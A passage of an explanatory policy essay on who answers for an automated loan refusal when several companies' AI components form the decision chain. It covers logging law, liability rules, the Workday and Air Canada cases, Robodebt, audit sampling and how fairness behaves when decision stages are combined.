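Correcting either error alone changes nothing, so the one-step test gives the absurd result that neither caused the refusal. *Causal Agent Replay* handles this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It averages the effect of each correction over every possible order of the corrections. Here, whichever correction comes second turns the refusal into an approval, so each error gets half the responsibility. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), Causal Agent Replay has been validated on only two artificial models.

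Shapley values don't help much with the mismatch over tax. The lender could fix it either by having the reader record income before tax or by rebuilding the risk model to use income after tax. Which component was wrong depends on what the companies had agreed, and rerunning the chain can't show that.

### What the law requires organisations to log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems that automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain for remote biometric identification, such as the input data behind a match, but not for credit scoring. Solozobov suggests that his six kinds of evidence could guide developers on what to include.

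Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Regulated financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. For credit scoring, these duties start on 2 December 2027.

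The duty covers only logs "under their control", so Ana's lender doesn't have to keep a log that only the bureau holds. A general-purpose document reader may not count as a high-risk system, in which case its supplier might not have to keep logs under these articles, even though the mistake happened there.

Colorado's minimum retention period is three years, compared with six months in the EU, but the extra time won't help Ana if the lender keeps its compliance records and deletes the payslips.

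### How much should a lender keep?

Storing traces costs little. The research traces in *TRAIL* average roughly 290,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), or a little over one megabyte. Traces for 50,000 refusals a year would therefore take up less than 60 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick, although scanned documents would add to it. But the annotators took 30 to 40 minutes per trace, so reading 50,000 would take about 29,000 hours. A lender can keep every trace if people read only the ones that someone disputes or an auditor selects.

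Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less. Ana's bank statements may show her union dues and her visits to a clinic, and a full trace could copy these details into the logs of several companies. The GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. A lender could hold one copy of each document under restricted access and put only a reference and a digital fingerprint in the trace. The fingerprint would reveal any later change to the document, but nobody could rebuild the document from it, so the lender would have to keep the original for as long as Ana can challenge the refusal.

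Solozobov's scheme allows light, sampled and full records. Sampling works well for routine monitoring but poorly for appeals, because Ana's case may not be in the sample. Keeping full records of refusals and lighter ones of approvals would be a reasonable compromise, since few people dispute a loan they received.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection than suppliers might suggest. The search for the fault behind Ana's refusal used each component's inputs, outputs and version, along with the lender's own scoring formula. It didn't need the document reader's code or the language model's internal workings. Suppliers could provide such records without revealing much, and if a dispute did depend on a model's internal workings, a regulator or court could examine them in confidence.

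Keeping records also affects the people who work with them. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems. Their organisations recorded information automatically in 87 per cent of cases, and 16 per cent had found problems such as missing details or inconsistencies in their records. Half the respondents reported positive changes, but 23 said that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed large amounts of data to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. The researchers recruited respondents online, and most had five years' experience or less, so the percentages may not hold for lenders.

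The officer's line in Ana's trace could provoke the same reaction. An officer who expects managers to judge them by that line can open every payslip without reading any of them, and the trace will look like careful review to the next investigator.

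## Who answers for a decision when several organisations built the system?

The trace shows that the document reader missed Ana's second payslip and that the officer signed without opening her file, but it doesn't show who must answer to her for the decision. The document-reading company delivered the 98 per cent accuracy it advertised. The credit bureau supplied a correct score, and the agent's vendor can point out that its software followed the lender's policy. The managers who wrote that policy never saw her application. All of them can give a reasonable account of their own part in the process that left Ana without a loan.

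### Many hands

When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, because large teams were writing programs that included other organisations' code.

In the arrangement Nissenbaum described, a vendor usually assembled the parts and sold a finished product. Cobbe and colleagues argue that chains make the problem worse because each company keeps running its own component and passes on only the output. Judging a component's risk requires knowing how it was made, which the supplier knows, and what it will be used for, which the customer knows. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no organisation has enough knowledge of both, or control over both, to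 assess the risks reliably.

Ana's case fits this description fairly well. The document-reading company could retrain its reader, but it may not know that one of its customers refuses everyone in the bottom fifth of a ranking. The same missed payslip might be harmless to a customer that only files documents. The lender knows what a wrong income figure can do to an applicant, but it can't retrain the reader or see what data the company tested it on.

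The argument is based on how companies sell cloud services rather than on a count of cases, and it is easy to overstate when the chain is fixed. Ana's lender could have tested the reader on old applications and learned how often it fails, though not why. The gap is wider when an agent picks its services during a run, because the full list of companies involved may not be clear until there is a result.

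Control is also uneven. A small lender depends on the supplier of its document-reading tool far more than the supplier depends on the lender. Cobbe and colleagues describe suppliers that offer non-negotiable standard contracts, reserve the right to change or withdraw the service, and disclaim liability for what happens when customers use it. These contracts may therefore give the most protection to the company best able to fix a fault.

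### Blame on the nearest person

When responsibility is this scattered, blame often falls on the person closest to the outcome. *Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this person after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, and so protect the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over the technology.

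One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. Much of the blame nevertheless fell on the operators.

Ana's loan officer was in a similar position. The summary gave Ana's monthly income as 2,100 euros, although the reader had found that amount on only one payslip. The trace will show an investigator that the officer signed after 70 seconds, but not that managers expected forty refusals an hour or that somebody bought the reader without testing it on people with two jobs.

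The nearest person can also be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was streaming a television programme on a phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that its software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish's argument is a reason to ask whether attention to the driver has led people to overlook everyone else's part in the death, though it doesn't excuse the driver for not watching the road.

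Drawing on a three-day workshop with thirty experts, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) states that an overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, authority to act, and procedures to follow. Ana's officer had the authority and could have opened the payslips, but had little time and no instructions for checking income. That makes the lender at least as responsible as the officer. In most legal systems, an employer must also pay for harm its staff cause in the course of their work, so the officer's main risk is losing the job.

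### The company that faces the public

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page where the airline said it didn't grant the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

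In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

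On this reasoning, Ana's lender would still be responsible for a letter that an agent drafted. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a person who relied on a misleading statement. In Ana's case the false figure misled the lender rather than Ana, so she would need a different kind of claim. The tribunal didn't have to consider whether a software supplier should share the cost, because Moffatt had sued only the airline.

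### When the supplier of a score becomes the decision-maker

The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) put responsibility on a supplier by holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated. The ruling therefore gives the duty to explain the score to the company that has the information.

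The ruling might require the credit bureau to explain Ana's score and let her contest it, but her score was correct. The incorrect income figure did at least as much damage, and the ruling doesn't easily extend to the company that produced it, because SCHUFA had predicted OQ's behaviour, whereas the document reader only copied a number from a page. Ana may therefore not have the same kind of rights against the supplier that made the mistake.

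The GDPR's rules on compensation may be more useful to Ana. If several organisations are involved in the same processing of personal data and are responsible for the damage it causes, each owes the person the whole amount, which lawyers call joint liability. Whoever pays can recover the others' shares from them. An organisation is not liable if it proves that it was not responsible in any way for the damage. Ana would have to show that somebody broke the GDPR, for instance by failing to take reasonable steps to keep her data accurate, and that this cost her money.

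The document-reading company would probably reply that it is only a "processor", which handles data on a customer's instructions. A processor is liable only if it breaches its own, more limited duties or departs from those instructions. According to Cobbe and colleagues, suppliers typically claim this role in their contracts, even when they use customers' data to improve their own services. The CJEU looks at what a company does, whatever the contract calls it, but Ana would need a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation to challenge the label.

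### Who counts as a developer?

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, one of the postponed rules on high-risk systems, a company takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original developer then no longer counts as the system's developer, but must give its successor the information, technical access and help that the successor can reasonably expect. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing what help they will provide, though most free and open-source components are exempt.

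The Colorado General Assembly also wrote rules for component makers, but those rules depend on what the supplier intended and knew. The table shows how both sets of rules apply to Ana's chain.

| Component | EU AI Act | Colorado act |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Its supplier must agree in writing to help the developer of the high-risk system | Its supplier is a developer if it designed or sold the reader for such decisions, but not if someone built it in without its actual knowledge |
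| Credit score | The bureau is the developer of its own high-risk system | The bureau is very likely a developer |
| Risk model | The lender is the developer | The lender is only a deployer, because it built the model for its own use |
| Agent | The lender becomes the developer if it turns a general office agent into one that assesses applicants | The vendor is a developer if it sold the agent for such decisions, but not if the lender changed its intended use |
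| Language model | The AI laboratory must document its model for companies that build on it, a separate duty in force since August 2025 | The AI laboratory is probably not a developer unless it knew of the use |

A lender that repurposes an office agent would have to test and document software that it can't see inside. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft AI Act for making customers responsible for work they could not do, while placing no duties on the company that had built the technology. They warned that some customers might simply pretend to comply. The final act answers part of this criticism by requiring the vendor to cooperate. But a vendor need not hand over its documentation if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, which it can do by adding a sentence to its terms of use.

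Colorado's test has a different weakness, which is that it gives component makers a reason not to ask how customers use their products. A document-reading company would lose its exemption once it knew that lenders used its product to make decisions. The same act defines a "material update" by what a developer "knows or reasonably should know", and legislators could have applied that standard to component makers as well. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that suppliers might have to check who their customers are and what they plan to do with the product, as banks already must with their own customers.

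### Dividing the bill in Colorado

Colorado's act deals with damages only in cases of discrimination. Developers and deployers can both be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and the court must divide fault between them according to the part each played. Joint liability applies only where existing law allows it.

Suppose Ana lives in Colorado and can show that the document reader's errors mainly affect women. The company that makes the reader is liable only if the reader materially influenced the decision and the lender used it in a way the company had intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. If the manual specifies one payslip per file and the lender let applicants upload two in one file, as Ana did, the company might pay nothing.

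The act also voids some indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's damages or legal costs. A developer can't use a contract to make a deployer pay for the developer's own discriminatory acts or omissions in these decisions, and a deployer can't do the same to a developer. A vendor keeps its indemnity if the customer used the product in a way the vendor had not intended and the vendor met its own duties to provide documentation. Companies may still buy insurance.

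This helps a small lender whose vendor's standard contract requires the customer to pay for everything. It also means the lender can't get a large vendor to cover the lender's own share. The act has little effect on contracts outside discrimination claims. If Ana's lender lost money because the document-reading company's tool was inaccurate, and no discrimination claim was involved, the company could still rely on its disclaimers.

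### Is faulty software a defective product?

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves that it was careless. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. As Jenkins and colleagues note, the directive makes clear that software, including AI, can be a product. An online service like the document reader can also be one.

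The directive helps people who can't see inside a system. The maker of a defective component can be liable together with the maker of the finished product, and the injured person can collect the full amount from either. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

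Ana cannot recover her money under the directive, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It compensates for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. If the lender's app had wiped the family photographs from her phone while uploading her payslips, she could claim for those, but not for the extra interest she paid another lender. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

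### Can applicants sue the vendor?

The best-known test of vendor liability is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday. Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none of them. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that the rejections often came within minutes. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. American discrimination law covers an employer as well as its "agent", in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. Mobley argues that Workday became an agent when employers handed it part of their hiring.

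In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the claims about unequal effects to proceed and dismissed those about intentional discrimination. Mobley alleged that the software took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just applying employers' criteria by rote. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes the judge's warning that distinguishing software from human decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

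In May 2025 the judge preliminarily allowed a group claim of age discrimination. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) quotes Workday as telling the court that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" using its tools in the relevant period, whereas Chang describes the same number as applications processed. Neither version shows how many applications the AI features scored.

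Two 2026 rulings involving Workday affect what vendors must answer for and what they must disclose. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June the judge allowed claims under California law. She held that a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. In May another judge had refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. That judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand it from them. Some of the other subpoenaed organisations had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

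On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to reject the proposed class actions and break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions, two different companies built the three features in dispute, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that those features scored the great majority of the people in the group.

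Workday also points out that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes any single rejection weaker evidence that the software discriminated. But most applications fail at any employer, so the matching results don't show that the software treated groups equally. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was in fact the employers' agent.

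A legal agent must be subject to the other party's control, which is hard to show when employers can't inspect the vendor's software. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, and that employers keep it because they can cancel the contract, switch off a feature or override a result. On this view, whether a vendor is an agent depends on how much weight its output carries. A company that supplies a database without scores, or publishes a model for anyone to run, is not an agent. A company whose recommendations recruiters almost never override is an agent, even if the recruiters formally make the decision.

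One difficulty is that the vendor's liability then depends on how careful its customers are. The same product would make its vendor an agent of an employer whose recruiters approve everything, but not of one whose recruiters read the applications. Workday makes the related argument that a court could judge the question only job by job. But vendors bear some responsibility for how their customers behave. As Chang notes, some advertise how much screening time their product saves, and a recruiter can hardly save most of their screening time and still read every application.

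These statutes cover jobs, not loans. If a court applied Chang's test to Ana's refusal, the agent's vendor would risk liability because the officer barely looked at the agent's draft before signing it. The document-reading company would seem to have supplied only a tool. Like the SCHUFA ruling, the test depends on influence over the decision, and the component that failed had a great deal of influence that was easy to miss.

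### Who should pay Ana?

Suppose the refusal cost Ana 2,000 euros in extra interest, and a court finds the lender 40 per cent at fault and the document-reading company 60 per cent. Legislators could make the lender liable for the whole chain and let it recover what its suppliers owe. They could instead make both companies jointly liable, or limit each company's liability to what it controlled. The table shows what Ana would receive under each rule if her claim succeeds.

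| Rule | Whom she has to sue | Both companies can pay | Document-reading company is bankrupt | Lender is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender answers for the chain | Lender | 2,000 euros | 2,000 euros | Nothing |
| Joint liability | Either | 2,000 euros | 2,000 euros | 2,000 euros |
| Liability matched to control | Both | 2,000 euros | 800 euros | 1,200 euros |

The simplest rule for Ana is to make the lender answer for the decision. European consumer law already does this for goods. A shopper with a broken kettle goes to the shop, which can then make its own claim against the manufacturer. Under the same rule, Ana wouldn't have to find out that a document-reading company was involved, or sue it abroad. Only the lender can give her the loan, so a request to reconsider the refusal has to go to the lender, whichever company has to pay compensation.

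Claims against individual customers work less well when one supplier's fault affects many of them. Mobley would have had to bring more than a hundred claims against employers, and each employer could have said that one rejection proves nothing. A claim against the supplier brings those rejections together in one case.

It can also leave small deployers with most of the loss. For example, a lender with 5,000 applications a year might use a supplier's document-reading tool that misses a payslip in 2 per cent of them. If 30 of those 100 applicants are wrongly refused a loan and lose 2,000 euros each, the lender owes 60,000 euros. The supplier's share is 36,000 euros, but its contract limits its liability to one year's fees, which are 2,500 euros at 50 cents an application, so the lender bears the other 57,500 euros.

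Chang expects vendors and employers to negotiate in their contracts who bears the risk. That is believable for Workday and a multinational, but a lender that clicked "accept" on a standard contract has not negotiated anything. For the right to recover compensation from suppliers to mean much, the law would have to override contract terms that limit the supplier's liability, at least when the customer is small and the supplier's component caused the loss. The Product Liability Directive protects small companies when they are the supplier, by letting small software makers agree with a manufacturer that it won't pursue them if their component is defective.

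Protecting the small lender completely would be a mistake, though. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for putting liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. An employee might need two minutes to compare the recorded income with the payslips, which costs one euro at 30 euros an hour. The lender could check all 5,000 applications for 5,000 euros and prevent most of the 60,000 euros in losses. But if 200 lenders of that size use the same reader, their checks together cost a million euros a year, and the supplier might correct the fault once for less. Making the lender and the supplier each bear part of the losses gives both a reason to prevent them.

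Of the options in the table, joint liability protects Ana best, because another company has to pay if one fails. The GDPR exempts blameless organisations, which largely meets the usual objection that she would sue the richest company, perhaps an AI laboratory whose model only wrote a letter and did nothing wrong. Without that exemption, laboratories might ban the use of their models for lending or refuse small customers. But a small lender that was 5 per cent at fault could still have to pay everything and then try to recover the rest from the other companies.

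Matching each company's liability to its control seems fairest between the companies. Cobbe and colleagues argue for this in general terms, because the parties in a chain do different things and some have little effect on the outcome. The rule also gives each company a reason to improve its own component. It is the worst of the three rules for Ana, because she has to identify every company, prove what each one controlled and collect from each separately. If nobody had enough knowledge and control to prevent the harm, she may get nothing.

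There is also no agreed way to measure control. Jenkins and colleagues say a scheme for measuring it would have to specify, among other things, which decisions and resources each party controls, what evidence would show each party's contribution, and when a duty to monitor or compensate passes from one party to another. They describe this as research that still needs to be done.

A law could divide the cost of compensation according to what each company controlled, without making Ana wait while they work out their shares. The lender would reconsider her application and pay her. If it couldn't pay, she could collect from any supplier whose component had contributed to the mistake. The companies would then argue among themselves about who had controlled what, using traces that Ana doesn't have. Suppliers would pass some of the cost on in their prices, and there is no good evidence yet on how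 much small lenders would pay. Legislators could limit that cost by covering only components that a supplier sold for decisions about people, or reasonably should have known its customers were using that way.

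## What can audits find that individual appeals miss?

If Ana wins her appeal, the lender may give her the loan but keep missing other people's second payslips. Similarly, in Australia, hundreds of people persuaded a tribunal that the government had no proper basis for the debts it claimed from them, but the government kept using the same calculation for everyone else.

### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government introduced Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid social security. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) explains that the software took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the figures differed and the person couldn't explain why, the department assumed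 it had overpaid them and claimed the money back with a 10 per cent fee.

Suppose a student earns 1,300 dollars a fortnight for ten fortnights, then claims a benefit for the other sixteen, when she earns nothing. The software averages her 13,000 dollars over all 26 fortnights, which gives 500 dollars each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 300, she appears to have been overpaid by 100 dollars in each of the sixteen fortnights. She gets a bill for 1,600 dollars plus a fee of 160, although she declared her income correctly and owes nothing.

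From 2016 to 2022, the first level of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal made 431 decisions that questioned the use of averaged income to prove debts and about 114 that accepted it. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaged income could not prove a debt, but the Robodebt scheme continued until 2020.

The government could lose these cases and carry on because hardly anyone knew about them. The tribunal heard them in private, at a level where it did not publish its decisions. Decisions at the next level were usually public, but the department didn't appeal. In May 2018 an official advised against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the department running the scheme also failed to tell the tribunal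 about earlier rulings, so each new applicant had to start again. It followed the rulings "only as far as was convenient" and disregarded what they meant for the scheme as a whole.

Very few people reached the tribunal. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) counts 794,000 false debts claimed from 526,000 people and calculates that about one in 2,000 reached external review. The 545 tribunal decisions above would make it nearer one in 1,460. At either rate, even a tribunal that decided every case correctly could not have fixed the scheme one debt at a time. The scheme ended only after a challenge in the Federal Court, and repayments, write-offs and settlements came to about 2.4 billion Australian dollars.

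### The reviews that failed

An auditor who compared a few dozen of these debts with people's fortnightly payslips would probably have found the fault within days. But the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, described several attempts to examine Robodebt, and together they cover the main kinds of audit.

| Kind of audit | Who carries it out | Example from Robodebt | What went wrong |
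|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The organisation's own staff | The department's acting head asked its lawyers in January 2017 whether averaging was lawful | The permanent head told staff to stop working on the answer |
| Commissioned | An outside firm that the organisation hires | The accountancy firm PwC reviewed the scheme from February to June 2017 | The department's head decided that PwC should not finalise or deliver its report |
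| Regulatory | A public body with legal powers | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 | Officials misled the Ombudsman |
| Independent | Outsiders acting on their own initiative | The barrister Peter Hanks explained the legal flaw at a conference in July 2017 | Senior officials received a summary that evening and did nothing |

The Ombudsman's investigation did some harm. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages in this way was unlawful. Officials at first withheld that advice from the Ombudsman, then falsely claimed they had changed the scheme to address it. The Ombudsman's published report included a letter from a department head vouching for the scheme's legality, and the government cited the report for years to defend the scheme.

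Australia's privacy regulator carried out three narrow assessments related to Robodebt. By choosing these over a formal investigation, it gave up the power to demand documents. Robodebt is therefore a good argument for audits, but only if auditors can see the evidence and publish their findings.

### How much does the auditor need to see?

Auditors of AI systems may get access to the model's outputs, its internals, the organisation's records and staff, or some combination of these. The table shows what an auditor could establish about Ana's lender with each type of access.

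| Access | What the auditor does | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Sends in invented applications and compares the results | The chain refuses applicants with two payslips more often than similar applicants with one | Which component is responsible, or how many real people it has affected |
| Model internals | Examines the code and the learned values, and runs tests that need them | The risk model gives great weight to income | Whether the income figures are true |
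| Records and staff | Compares traces with payslips, reads policies and interviews officers | The reader misses second payslips and officers don't open the files | How a model would behave in a situation that has not yet come up |

Output-only access is often called black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more. With only outputs, auditors can't study the parts of a system separately, may miss failures that their tests don't trigger, and learn little about how to fix what they find. The organisation may also be able to recognise the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for instance, detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

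*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on access and evidence in AI auditing, treats output access as the minimum an auditor should get, partly because it protects trade secrets and is easy to standardise. What an auditor needs beyond that depends on what the audit is supposed to prove. Casper and colleagues also consider output access insufficient for some purposes, and they suggest secure facilities and legal agreements to prevent the leaks of company secrets that companies fear from deeper access.

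An auditor of a lender like Ana's would learn more from its records than from the inside of any model. The auditor could find the missed payslips by comparing two columns of figures, and studying the language model's billions of learned values would reveal nothing more about them. Those values matter more for predicting how an agent might respond to an unusual instruction that no customer has tried yet.

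### What a clean sample shows

Suppose auditors draw 300 of the lender's refusals at random, check each against the original documents and find no errors. That doesn't mean there are none. If 1 per cent of all refusals were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5 per cent.

If auditors check 300 randomly chosen refusals and find no errors, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked. For a lender that refuses 50,000 people a year, a rate just under 1 per cent could still mean almost 500 wrongful refusals.

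| Cases checked, with no errors | Highest plausible error rate | Wrongful refusals out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 4,750 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1,480 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

The top row matters for people like Ana because a random sample of everyone gives little information about a small group. If a tenth of the refused applicants have two employers, a sample of 300 contains only about 30 of them. The auditors could find no errors, and the lender could still be wrongly refusing more than 9 per cent of applicants with two jobs.

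Auditors who know which group to worry about can draw all 300 files from it, which lowers the limit for that group to 1 per cent. They can use appeals to identify such a group. Ana's complaint is a reason to check people with two payslips, just as the tribunal's rulings could have led Australian auditors to people with irregular earnings.

The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every error they see and that the system stays the same. Auditors who read only the agent's summaries will miss some errors. If the document-reading company releases a new version the following week, the result describes software the lender no longer uses.

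### When fair steps make an unfair chain

Audits can also find unfairness between groups, which a single case usually doesn't show. Ana can see that the lender refused her, but not whether it refuses women more often than men. In the United States, agencies that enforce employment discrimination law use the four-fifths rule as a rough test. They compare the share of applicants an employer selects from each group, and treat a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign.

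Suppose an employer screens CVs with one company's software and scores video interviews with another's. A thousand people from each of two groups apply.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the CV screen | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 0.85 |
| Pass the interview | 360 of 600 (60%) | 260 of 510 (51%) | 0.85 |
| Pass both | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 0.72 |

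Both products meet the rule, and both suppliers could publish an audit showing this, but the hiring process as a whole fails because the ratios multiply (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). With five such stages, the ratio would fall to 0.44. A two-stage process with equal ratios would need about 0.89 at each stage to reach 0.8 overall.

Auditing only the final result can mislead too. If the CV screen passed 60 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B, its ratio would be 0.75. An interview tool that passed 60 per cent of the remaining group A applicants and 66 per cent of group B would bring the overall ratio up to 0.83. The process would then pass an audit of its final result, even though the CV screen had turned away 150 more people from group B than from group A. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a balanced overall result does not excuse a discriminatory step. An auditor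 should therefore test each stage as well as the whole process.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved more general results of this kind in *Fairness Under Composition*. They mostly use a definition called individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of a good outcome. One of their examples is a website with room for a single advertisement.

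Say that two people are equally qualified for a job, and the recruiter bids to show each of them its advertisement 80 per cent of the time. A grocery company, which pays more and so always wins when it bids, bids for one of them 60 per cent of the time and for the other 20 per cent, because the first buys more groceries. Each advertiser is treating people fairly for its own purposes. The chance of seeing the job advertisement is

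(1 − chance that the grocer bids) × chance that the recruiter bids.

The keen grocery shopper therefore sees the job advertisement 0.4 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of the time, and the other person sees it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time. Nobody at either company intended this, and an audit of the recruiter's software alone would find nothing. Dwork and Ilvento propose choosing an advertiser at random first, then asking whether it wants to bid. If each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, both people see the job advertisement 40 per cent of the time. The website may lose money, since it will sometimes pick an advertiser that doesn't want the space.

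Their theorem shows that fair components can combine into an unfair system. It doesn't show how often this happens in lending or hiring, which would have to be measured. They also warn that group ratios can hide unfair treatment of smaller groups. An employer might achieve parity by race and by sex while treating mothers of one ethnic group badly, and it may not be allowed to record who has children. They conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system can't reliably show whether the system is fair.

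### New York's hiring audits

New York City has one of the longest-running laws requiring such audits. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

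The auditor calculates selection ratios like those above by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no pass mark and, according to the city's guidance, doesn't require employers to take any particular action on the results, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The rules also leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the software and how to interpret the evidence. An employer can leave out some of its past data, such as data from a particular period, if it discloses this. Because the law requires an audit of each tool, an employer that uses two tools in sequence could publish two ratios of 0.85 and never calculate the combined ratio of 0.72.

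The data may also be poor. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) collects and analyses audits done under the law, and lists data requirements and data reliability among the main problems.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants at first. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tool because people had enough say in hiring. The title refers to the fact that an outsider couldn't tell these employers from ones that ignored the law.

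In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025 (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Among 32 companies, the city had found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases at the same companies that the city had missed, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

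The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced. Applicants in these cases often don't know that software screened them, so they are unlikely to complain. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore hear least about employers that conceal their use of AI.

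The city department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. Checking the same 32 companies again would be a simple way to find out whether the department has improved. City & State (2026) reported in August that the city had only partly carried out the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations about AI in city agencies, and still relied on those agencies to report which tools they use.

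### Auditing a product in use

Hiring audits mostly test tools that produce a score or a ranking. Products built around language models are harder to test because people can ask them anything and the answers vary. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) presents a method for auditing these products and an audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which combines a language model with product information.

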